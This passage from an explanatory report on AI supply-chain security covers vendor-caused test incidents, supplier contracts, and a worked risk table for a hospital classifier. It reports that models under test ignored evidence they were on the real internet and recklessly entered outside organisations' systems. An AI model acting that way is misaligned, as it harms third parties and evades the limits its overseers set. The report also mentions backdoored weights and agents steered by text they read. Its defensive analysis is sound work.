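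On November 3, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a Bloomberg conference in London that the company had not configured the isolation controls for these tests. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, Lahav cited time pressure and said the company had corrected the problem the same day, presumably meaning the day it learned of it. But the earliest known incident was in January, and Anthropic didn't find the problem until July.

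Irregular also bears more of the blame in this account than in some others. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations about internet access. If that's right, a better checklist at Irregular would have solved only part of the problem.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents were mainly a problem of managing a supplier, rather than of four companies losing control of four models. Anthropic expressed a similar view in July but revised it in September, after concluding that its models had misread or ignored evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. It still believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated. The supplier's error was therefore necessary for the harm,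 but a more cautious model might have stopped sooner.

### How sharing a supplier multiplies a failure

Suppose four AI companies each run their own security tests, and each has a 5% chance of a serious error in a given year. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four have one in the same year is about 1 in 160,000. If they all use one outside firm with the same 5% error rate, and its errors affect every customer, all four are affected about once in 20 years. As with packages published from one account, sharing a contractor makes failures rarer but larger. The average stays at 0.2 affected companies a year.

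The firm may be better at the work. If its error rate is only 2%, each customer is safer than it would be alone, and the average number of companies affected each year falls to 0.08. But anyone who relies on all four companies, such as a government that wants to compare their models, now faces a 2% chance each year that all four have the same problem, up from almost zero when the companies worked separately. Choosing the same supplier can therefore be sensible for each company even though the result is bad for everyone else.

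Sharing a supplier is more dangerous than this calculation suggests, because a supplier that holds several companies' secrets is more attractive to thieves. The LiteLLM attackers probably didn't choose Mercor in advance, since they hit thousands of companies, but Mercor's client list would have made its data more valuable once they had it.

Irregular's problem spread because the same firm prepared tests for all four companies. It was an accident, so having famous clients didn't make it more likely.

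### Whether specialist firms are safer

AI companies have good reasons to use outside specialists. Anthropic says its partners offer more kinds of tests than it could build alone, and an independent view. A company that tests its own model may be tempted to accept a reassuring result, especially just before a release.

Doing the work internally wouldn't have prevented every problem in these cases. An AI company that wrote all its own training data could still have installed the malicious version of LiteLLM. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company found configuration errors in its own test environments too. Models had used some of these errors, but none led to a breach of an outside system.

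A shared supplier can also spread a warning quickly. Irregular told OpenAI about its incident two days after Anthropic told Irregular what it had discovered. If OpenAI had used a different firm with the same fault, Anthropic's discovery wouldn't have led anyone to check that firm's records, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

The criticism of Irregular is that containing a model during a test is a basic part of its job. Irregular said that monitoring is difficult because security tests involve a lot of activity that looks like an attack. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec replied in The Record that this "seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services".

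Irregular is more fairly compared with another specialist, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had a similar problem that summer, although it had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's monitoring detected unusual activity on July 28, three days after the tests began, and staff contained it within about an hour. Incidents at Irregular went unnoticed for months. How closely people monitor the tests seems to matter more than whether they work for the AI company.

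Irregular's technology chief, Omer Nevo, told Globes after the incidents that the company had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had become stronger (*Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, 2026). Days later, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that the company was raising money. Customers may have stayed because they think Irregular has learned from its mistake, or because they have few other firms to turn to. If they have few alternatives, they can't rely on the threat of leaving to keep the firm careful, and have to put their requirements in the contract.

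### Contracts and audits

A testing contract should state who makes sure that the test environment is isolated, and who checks. In Irregular's case each side seems to have assumed too much about the other. Anthropic now asks every outside firm that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to:

- block internet access by default and verify this before every evaluation
- check for weaknesses in the environment, and make sure the task can be solved
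- tell the model which systems it may and may not use
- monitor each run as it happens and stop any run that goes outside the agreed limits

OpenAI announced a review of the same subjects. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests. This is the safest choice, but Irregular had argued that some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Offline tests could underestimate what a model can do.

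The contract should also give the tester enough time. Irregular's tests involve thousands of simulations, and it usually has 48 to 72 hours to finish them. The customer sets the release date, so it is partly responsible for the time pressure. The customer could agree in advance that no test starts until the isolation check has passed, even if this delays the release.

An audit that relied on a questionnaire would probably have missed the error, because in June Irregular would have answered in good faith that its tests were isolated. Reading a sample of the results wouldn't have worked well either. A random 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six harmful ones. But the connection was open whether or not a model used it, so an engineer could have found it in a minute by trying to load a web page from the test machine.

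After an incident, somebody other than the supplier and the customer should investigate. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, access to the transcripts and to employees who can share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended. Anthropic's customers and critics will have more reason to trust METR's findings than another account from either company, although METR still depends on Anthropic for access.

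### Duties to notify

A supplier with competing customers may have promised each one not to reveal anything about that customer's tests, including that something went wrong. The contracts could solve this by requiring the supplier to tell every customer within a day or two about a fault that may affect them all, without naming the customer that found it. They could also set a deadline for the supplier to publish a basic account. The four AI companies could then investigate at their own pace without leaving the public to think for seven weeks that fewer companies were involved.

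EU law already requires a supplier that handles personal data for a customer to report a breach of that data to the customer without undue delay. The customer then usually has 72 hours to tell the regulator. These rules would cover a labelling firm that lost a hospital's patient records, but they might not cover the theft of marking schemes, which can be valuable without containing any personal data.

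The organizations whose systems the models entered had no contract with anyone involved. They depended on the AI companies or Irregular to tell them that this had happened. The Record found that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had notified regulators.

US politicians have asked for more information, with limited success. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how Meta authorizes tests with reduced safeguards. In September, the Office of Representative Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released its logs or fully answered most of the questions in an earlier letter. Anthropic has published one lightly edited transcript and said in July that releasing more could expose the affected organizations. That is a good reason not to publish the logs, but a regulator could read them in confidence.

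### Collecting less data and limiting access

Suppliers can limit what a breach exposes by storing less data. Mercor's privacy policy says it collects résumés, work histories, interview recordings, images from interviews and account credentials. If the claims about the theft are right, interview recordings and identity documents made up nearly three quarters of the stolen data. Mercor needs to check who its contractors are, and US tax rules give it a reason to keep Social Security numbers. But after a passport check, the company could often delete the image and keep a note of the result. It could also delete most interview recordings soon after deciding whether to hire someone.

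AI companies can require this because they are paying. They also have a reason to do so beyond the contractors' privacy, since a criminal with a contractor's passport and interview video could impersonate that person and apply to work on another company's project.

Contractors' own access needs limits as well. According to Mercor's help pages, projects can use Slack, Airtable and Notion, all of which make it easy to share documents widely. Someone writing questions for one client needs only that client's instructions. Separate workspaces for each client, and accounts that close when a project ends, would limit what a thief could read with one stolen login. These measures wouldn't stop an expert who works for two rivals from remembering what the first wanted. A contract can forbid the expert from using that knowledge, but nobody can easily check whether the expert complies.

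The hospital team has little power over a large labelling firm's security, but it decides what data to send. It can remove patients' names, dates of birth and original file names from the slides, give each slide a random code, and keep the list that matches codes to patients at the hospital. It can also send a few hundred slides at a time and require the firm to delete each batch after returning the labels. The firm could still outline the tumours badly, so the pathologist should check a random sample of every batch before anyone trains a model on it.

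## Using lifecycle phases to find where the risk lies

Checking the labelling firm's work is one of dozens of precautions the hospital team could take, and its five engineers don't have time for all of them. To choose, they could list what each phase of the project depends on and start with whatever could do the most harm before anyone noticed.

### The method

1. List the dependencies in each lifecycle phase under software, hardware and personnel. Most engineers will think of packages without help, but the other two headings remind them to include scanners and support staff.
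2. Write down who controls each dependency, what it could reach if it turned malicious, and how the team would notice a change.
3. Mark the point of entry and the point of effect.
4. Score reach and difficulty of noticing from 1 to 3, multiply the two scores, and sort the list.
5. Starting from the top, choose a control for each dependency and one person to put it in place. Then score the list again.

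| Score | Reach | Difficulty of noticing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Project information, or a single measurement | An automatic alert would reveal the change |
| 2 | The classifier's answers, or patients' slides | Somebody would have to look for the change |
| 3 | Keys, or systems beyond the classifier | Nothing the team does would reveal the change |

The reach score should reflect what a dependency could access, whether or not it needs to. The scanner in LiteLLM's pipeline, for example, could read the publishing token.

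### The hospital team's table

Suppose the team pins its packages by version number but not by hash, keeps a long-lived publishing key in its build service, and starts from a base model in the safetensors format. These twelve rows cover every phase and all three types, though a complete table would have more.

| Phase | Dependency | Who controls it | What it could reach | How the team would notice a change |
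|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | E-mail and shared documents (software) | Hospital IT staff, office-software company | Plans, supplier contacts | IT staff review sign-ins |
| Development | Packages, including transitive ones (software) | Hundreds of maintainers | Engineers' keys, later the hospital server | Only through a public warning |
| Development | Coding agent (software) | AI company, and anyone whose text the agent reads | Everything in an engineer's account | An engineer reads the command log |
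| Development | Engineers (personnel) | Hospital group | Code, slides, publishing key | A colleague reads the change |
| Development | Labellers (personnel) | Labelling firm | What the classifier learns to call a tumour | The pathologist checks a sample |
| Training | Base model (software) | Publisher, model-sharing site | The classifier's answers | No reliable check for a backdoor |
| Training | Rented GPU machine (hardware) | Cloud company | Slides, and weights during training | No current check |
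| Build and release | Build service and plug-ins (software) | Code host, plug-in maintainers | Publishing key, every release | No current check |
| Evaluation | Pathologist who sets the reference answers (personnel) | Hospital group | The accuracy figure | No second reading |
| Deployment | Hospital server and its management controller (hardware) | Hospital IT staff, manufacturer | Laboratory system | IT staff check logins and firmware |
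| Deployment | Support engineers (personnel) | Supplier | Hospital server, laboratory system | Automatic alert at each remote login |
| Operation | Slide scanners and their updates (hardware) | Manufacturers | Every new image | Pathologists may see a fault |

The ranking follows from the scores. Where scores are equal, the routes that attackers are known to use come first.

| Rank | Dependency | Reach × difficulty | Enters during | Does harm during | First control |
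|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build service | 3 × 3 = 9 | Build and release | Operation | Keep the publishing key away from jobs that run plug-ins |
| 2 | Packages | 3 × 3 = 9 | Development | Development or later | Install by hash, after a week's wait |
| 3 | Coding agent | 3 × 2 = 6 | Development | Development | Isolated workspace and a limited account |
| 4 | Engineers | 3 × 2 = 6 | Development | Any later phase | Second reader for loss and release code |
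| 5 | Hospital server | 3 × 2 = 6 | Deployment | Operation | Separate network for the management controller |
| 6 | Base model | 2 × 3 = 6 | Training | Operation | Use the original publisher's file |
| 7 | Rented GPU machine | 2 × 3 = 6 | Training | Operation | Repeat the training run on another machine |
| 8 | Labellers | 2 × 2 = 4 | Development | Operation | Give some slides to two labellers and compare |
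| 9 | Slide scanners | 2 × 2 = 4 | Operation | Operation | Rescan one reference slide every week |
| 10 | Pathologist | 1 × 3 = 3 | Evaluation | Deployment | Second pathologist reads a sample |
| 11 | Support engineers | 3 × 1 = 3 | Deployment | Operation | Open their accounts only for each visit |
| 12 | E-mail | 1 × 2 = 2 | Planning | Any later phase | Two-factor login |

Seven of the twelve would do their harm during operation, but of those seven only the scanners also enter during operation. So the pathologists and IT staff would be the first to see damage from choices the engineers made months earlier. Both groups need a copy of the table, and a pathologist who sees a run of strange results needs to know which engineer to call.

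Marking the point of effect also shows when a control is incomplete. An isolated workspace would keep a malicious package away from the engineers' keys. It wouldn't lower the package's reach score, though, because the same package later runs on the hospital server. The team would also have to restrict the server's link to the laboratory system so that the classifier could only receive slides and return results.

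The scores are crude. A 6 isn't twice as dangerous as a 3, and two sensible people could disagree about half the rows. The scores also leave out likelihood, so they undervalue some good controls. Waiting a week before installing packages makes a compromise much less likely, but it doesn't change what a bad package could reach or how the team would notice one. The ranking is good enough for deciding what to do this month, but not for anything finer.

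### Earlier guidance

Herpig (2020), in *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain*, a study for a German think tank, also divides machine learning into stages to look for weak points, with five stages for data and five for training. Herpig asks whose security each stage depends on and whether an attacker could target a particular victim there. An attacker who poisons a public dataset will probably affect whoever downloads it, whereas one who tampers with data after a developer has labelled it knows whose model will learn from it.

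Herpig underrated insiders in expecting targeted attacks to come mostly from well-resourced governments. If ByteDance's allegations are true, an intern with an ordinary login sabotaged a particular project.

One of Herpig's examples is a good argument for thinking about phases together. A company collects pictures of traffic signs for a learner drivers' app without taking particular security measures, and somebody later uses them to train a self-driving car. The hospital could make the same mistake by training on slides that a medical school had scanned for teaching. The people who stored those slides had no reason to guard against tampering, so the team should check them as carefully as slides from a stranger.

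The counterintelligence centre of ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, issued short guidance in about 2022. The guidance advises organizations to find out where their data came from, who could have changed it, and how likely a service provider is to misuse its access at any phase. ODNI considers existing methods of managing supply-chain risk adequate, as long as organizations apply them differently to machine learning.

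The US standards agency NIST has a more detailed framework for secure software development. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) extended it to AI in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They group tasks by practice, such as protecting software or responding to vulnerabilities, and give each task a high, medium or low priority. Protecting model weights is a high priority, and they suggest considering whether any human needs direct access to them. Safer file formats for models come under a low-priority task. That priority looks too low after the malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, since switching to safetensors takes little work and removes one kind of attack.

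The profile's title refers to large general-purpose models, but the hospital could use most of the profile's tasks for a small classifier. Booth and colleagues describe the profile as a starting point to adapt rather than a checklist. They also advise recording which parts of a model the secure practices don't cover, and the team could usefully add a column for this to its table.

The Australian guidance of October 2025 covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services, and lists questions to ask suppliers. In March 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate revised it with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The revision advises organizations to model threats, prepare a response plan for supply-chain incidents, and quarantine outside data until they have tested it. It also removes some survey figures, including a claim that about 25%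 of organizations had been victims of data poisoning, which now refers only to "several organisations".

| Guidance | Arranged by | Hardware | Personnel | Deployment and operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herpig, 2020 | Stage | Short section | Mainly staff training | Leaves out deployment |
| ODNI, about 2022 | Main concepts | One phrase | Who had access to a model, but nothing on insiders | Mentions them briefly |
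| NIST AI profile, 2024 | Practice | No task | Roles, training and limited access | Leaves them out |
| Australia, 2025 and 2026 | Component | Short section | Staff training and access to data | Covers them |

None of the four documents recommends vetting employees or describes how to handle a maintainer like Jia Tan. Their advice on hardware is also limited, although the Australian Signals Directorate recommends signed firmware and separate management networks. A team that used only these documents could therefore fill in the software column well but leave much of the hardware and people columns blank.

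### What is binding, and what changed in 2026

The hospital team is not required to follow any of this guidance. NIST's profile is voluntary outside government, and the Australian document gives general advice, not legal requirements.

The US government used to require something stronger from its own suppliers. Before using certain software, federal agencies had to obtain a form in which the producer attested to its security practices (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). Vought ended that requirement in January, calling the process "unproven and burdensome" (*Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, 2026). Agencies may still use the form, but must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. Vought also criticizes the old policy for neglecting insecure hardware, which is a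 fair criticism of most of the guidance above.

NIST is updating the framework that its AI profile builds on. It published a draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), in December and took comments until January 30, 2026. In April, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page listed no revision of the AI profile.

### Bills of materials for AI

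A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. It is mainly useful when somebody discovers a bad component. With an SBOM for every program on its server, the hospital team could have searched for LiteLLM on the morning of the October attack and found copies that other tools had installed.

In May 2026, the G7, a group of seven large democracies and the EU, published minimum contents for an AI bill of materials (G7, 2026). CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026) reports that these include models, datasets, software, providers and licences. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the list to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

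CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from many countries, followed in July with a new general list. It replaces a 2021 US list and also applies to AI software and online services, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* notes. The revised Australian guidance tells organizations to require both kinds of bill from their suppliers.

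The G7 list is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act contains similar obligations that will bind companies once they take effect. US law already requires makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to give the regulator an SBOM. This requirement could affect the hospital group if it sold its classifier.

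A bill of materials describes a product, so it usually omits the tools and people that made it. LiteLLM's bill would probably not have mentioned Trivy, which ran in the pipeline but wasn't part of the package, or the engineers whose tokens could approve a release.

A correct bill of materials can also list a malicious component without flagging it. LiteLLM 1.107.0 was an official release with the right name, and a bill generated that morning would have listed it as an official release. The bill helps only after someone else has found the malware. It also goes out of date with each update, so the build service should generate it automatically, and the team should keep a copy where an intruder in that service can't edit it.

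### What a list by phase leaves out

Development is cyclical, and Cesarano and Monperrus describe how records from a working system return to the people preparing data for the next version. If the hospital's pathologists correct the classifier's mistakes, the engineers will want to train on those corrections. A compromised scanner or pathologist's account would then introduce bad data during operation that does harm when the next model is trained. To address this, the team can review the table before each retraining and list the old system as a dependency of the new one.

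Credentials don't belong to a single phase either. A build service may hold keys that work in several phases, and the team could easily miss its importance by listing it only under build and release. The October attack on LiteLLM began with an experimental agent platform, which most people would have listed under development, but the platform's GitHub token let the attacker change the release process. The team needs a second list that records where each credential is stored, what it can change, and when it expires.

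Rows in a table also hide the way one compromise leads to another. To find such chains, the team can start with one dependency, write down everything it can change, then write down everything those things can change, and continue until nothing new appears. For the coding agent, this might give:

coding agent → code repository → build service → release → hospital server → laboratory system

If the build service automatically releases whatever is in the repository, an agent that can write only to the repository can still affect the hospital server. Limiting the agent's account wouldn't fix this. Requiring an engineer to inspect and approve each release would keep the agent's changes from reaching the server automatically, along with changes from every other dependency that can change the repository.

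People fill in the table with what they believe, which may be wrong, and this problem is the hardest to fix. Irregular would have listed its tests as offline, and LiteLLM might have listed its leaked master key as revoked. The team should therefore test the table's most important entries.

### Four gaps in AI supply chains

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems lack verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability, which ordinary software has to a greater extent. A table of lifecycle phases can help a team decide where it needs these properties most, but it doesn't supply them.

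Verifiability means anyone can independently check that a file is what its producer claims. This is difficult for a model because training rarely gives the same weights twice. A signed record of training helps only if the signer is honest and secure. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking whether a repeated run falls within the expected range of results, or having the hardware sign a record of the process. They don't think either method is ready for the largest training runs, though exactly repeatable training, such as Gensyn's, has since brought verification closer to working at that scale.

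Versioning means recording a complete set of parts that work together so that developers can return to it later. Package managers do this for code, but they don't record that a small add-on to a model works only with the exact model it was trained on. Outside services are even harder to version because the provider can replace a model without changing its name. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy on questions about prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. If the hospital used an outside model to draft reports, it couldn't return to the old version unless the provider still offered it.

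Observability means that a team can detect a change in behaviour and trace it to the part that caused it. Ordinary programs often crash when two parts are incompatible, but a model keeps giving plausible answers. Suppose the classifier starts missing small tumours in the same fortnight that the hospital updates a scanner, a package and the image viewer. Without records, the engineers would have to guess which change was responsible. They could save the model's hash, the package list and the scanner's software version with every result. Cesarano and Monperrus see storing such records as a challenge for large services, but a hospital that scans a few hundred slides a day could easily do it.

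Traceability means being able to list everything that went into a model and everything later made from it. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion captioned images. They recommended withdrawing models trained on it where possible, but nobody had a list of those models. Bills of materials don't yet solve this because each describes a single product. Somebody would have to connect them across companies, and many companies have commercial or legal reasons to keep their data sources secret.

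### STRIDE, attack trees and ATLAS

Security engineers have other ways of looking for threats, and some are better than a table at showing how parts connect.

STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers developed in 1999, usually starts with a data-flow diagram. The team draws the people, programs and data stores in the system, connects them with arrows, and marks the boundaries between parts that different people control. It then considers six kinds of threat at each point. Someone might:

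- pretend to be somebody else (spoofing)
- change data or code (tampering)
- deny having done something (repudiation)
- read something secret (information disclosure)
- stop the system from working (denial of service)
- gain permissions they shouldn't have (elevation of privilege)

For the arrow from the labelling firm to the hospital's storage, the team would ask whether an outsider could send labels in the firm's name, alter them on the way, or see the slides. This is more thorough than a single row in the phase table. But the diagram usually shows the system as it runs, so the team could easily leave out the people who maintain the system's packages. The team also has no category, among the six, that would lead it to look specifically for hidden behaviour in weights.

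An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and branches into the ways to reach it. Some branches are alternatives, while others require several steps. Suppose an attacker wants to publish a false release of the classifier. Stealing the publishing key would take 10 days' work. The attacker could instead take over an engineer's account, which would take 5 days, and then get a malicious change past a reviewer, which would take another 20.

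cheapest attack = min(10, 5 + 20) = 10 days

Doubling the effort needed to fool the reviewer would not help, because the attacker would steal the key anyway. Removing the key would raise the effort needed for the easiest attack to 25 days. The phase table can't show this, since it scores each dependency separately. The numbers in a real tree are guesses, but comparing them can still be useful when one route is obviously much easier than the others.

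A team can start its tree from an existing one. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, Ladisa and colleagues built a tree in 2023 for attacks on open-source software, with 107 ways to attack and 33 safeguards. It would help the hospital team with packages and build services, but not with GPU memory or the labelling firm.

MITRE, a non-profit US research organization, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It draws on real incidents and research demonstrations, and its case studies include the PyTorch compromise of December 2022. The revised Australian guidance corresponds broadly to one ATLAS technique, AI Supply Chain Compromise. ATLAS is useful for checking a finished table for omissions, but it doesn't show which techniques matter most at the hospital, and an attack may succeed before anyone has added it to the catalogue.

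For a team of five engineers, the phase table is the best place to start because the pathologist and IT staff can help fill it in without learning a new notation. The team could then draw a data-flow diagram around the two or three highest-ranked dependencies and a small attack tree for the outcome it fears most. Doing this for every component would take time the team needs for the controls.

### Whether these methods prevent attacks

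The case for these methods rests mainly on expert judgement. Booth and colleagues write that following NIST's practices "should help" to reduce vulnerabilities, but they don't measure how much. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that the effectiveness of AI security tools can be hard to verify. The US government has called its former attestation process unproven, but that is a criticism of the paperwork and doesn't show that the underlying practices fail.

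Some research measures how well people use the methods. Ladisa and colleagues surveyed security experts and developers, who mostly judged their attack tree to be correct and useful. Scandariato and colleagues found that computer-science students using STRIDE identified mostly valid threats but overlooked many others. Both results are about finding threats and don't establish that a team will suffer fewer attacks.

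Measuring that would be difficult because serious compromises are rare. Suppose 5% of teams suffer one each year, and using the phase table reduces this to 4%. A one-year trial would need about 6,700 teams with the table and 6,700 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even if the table halved the rate to 2.5%, the trial would still need about 900 teams in each group. Teams would also have to notice their compromises and report them honestly.

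The hospital team can more easily test whether its table is accurate. With the IT department's agreement, one engineer could add a harmless, unexpected package to a test release and tell nobody else on the team. If the others had given that route a 1 for difficulty of noticing and the package were still there a week later, they would know the score was wrong.
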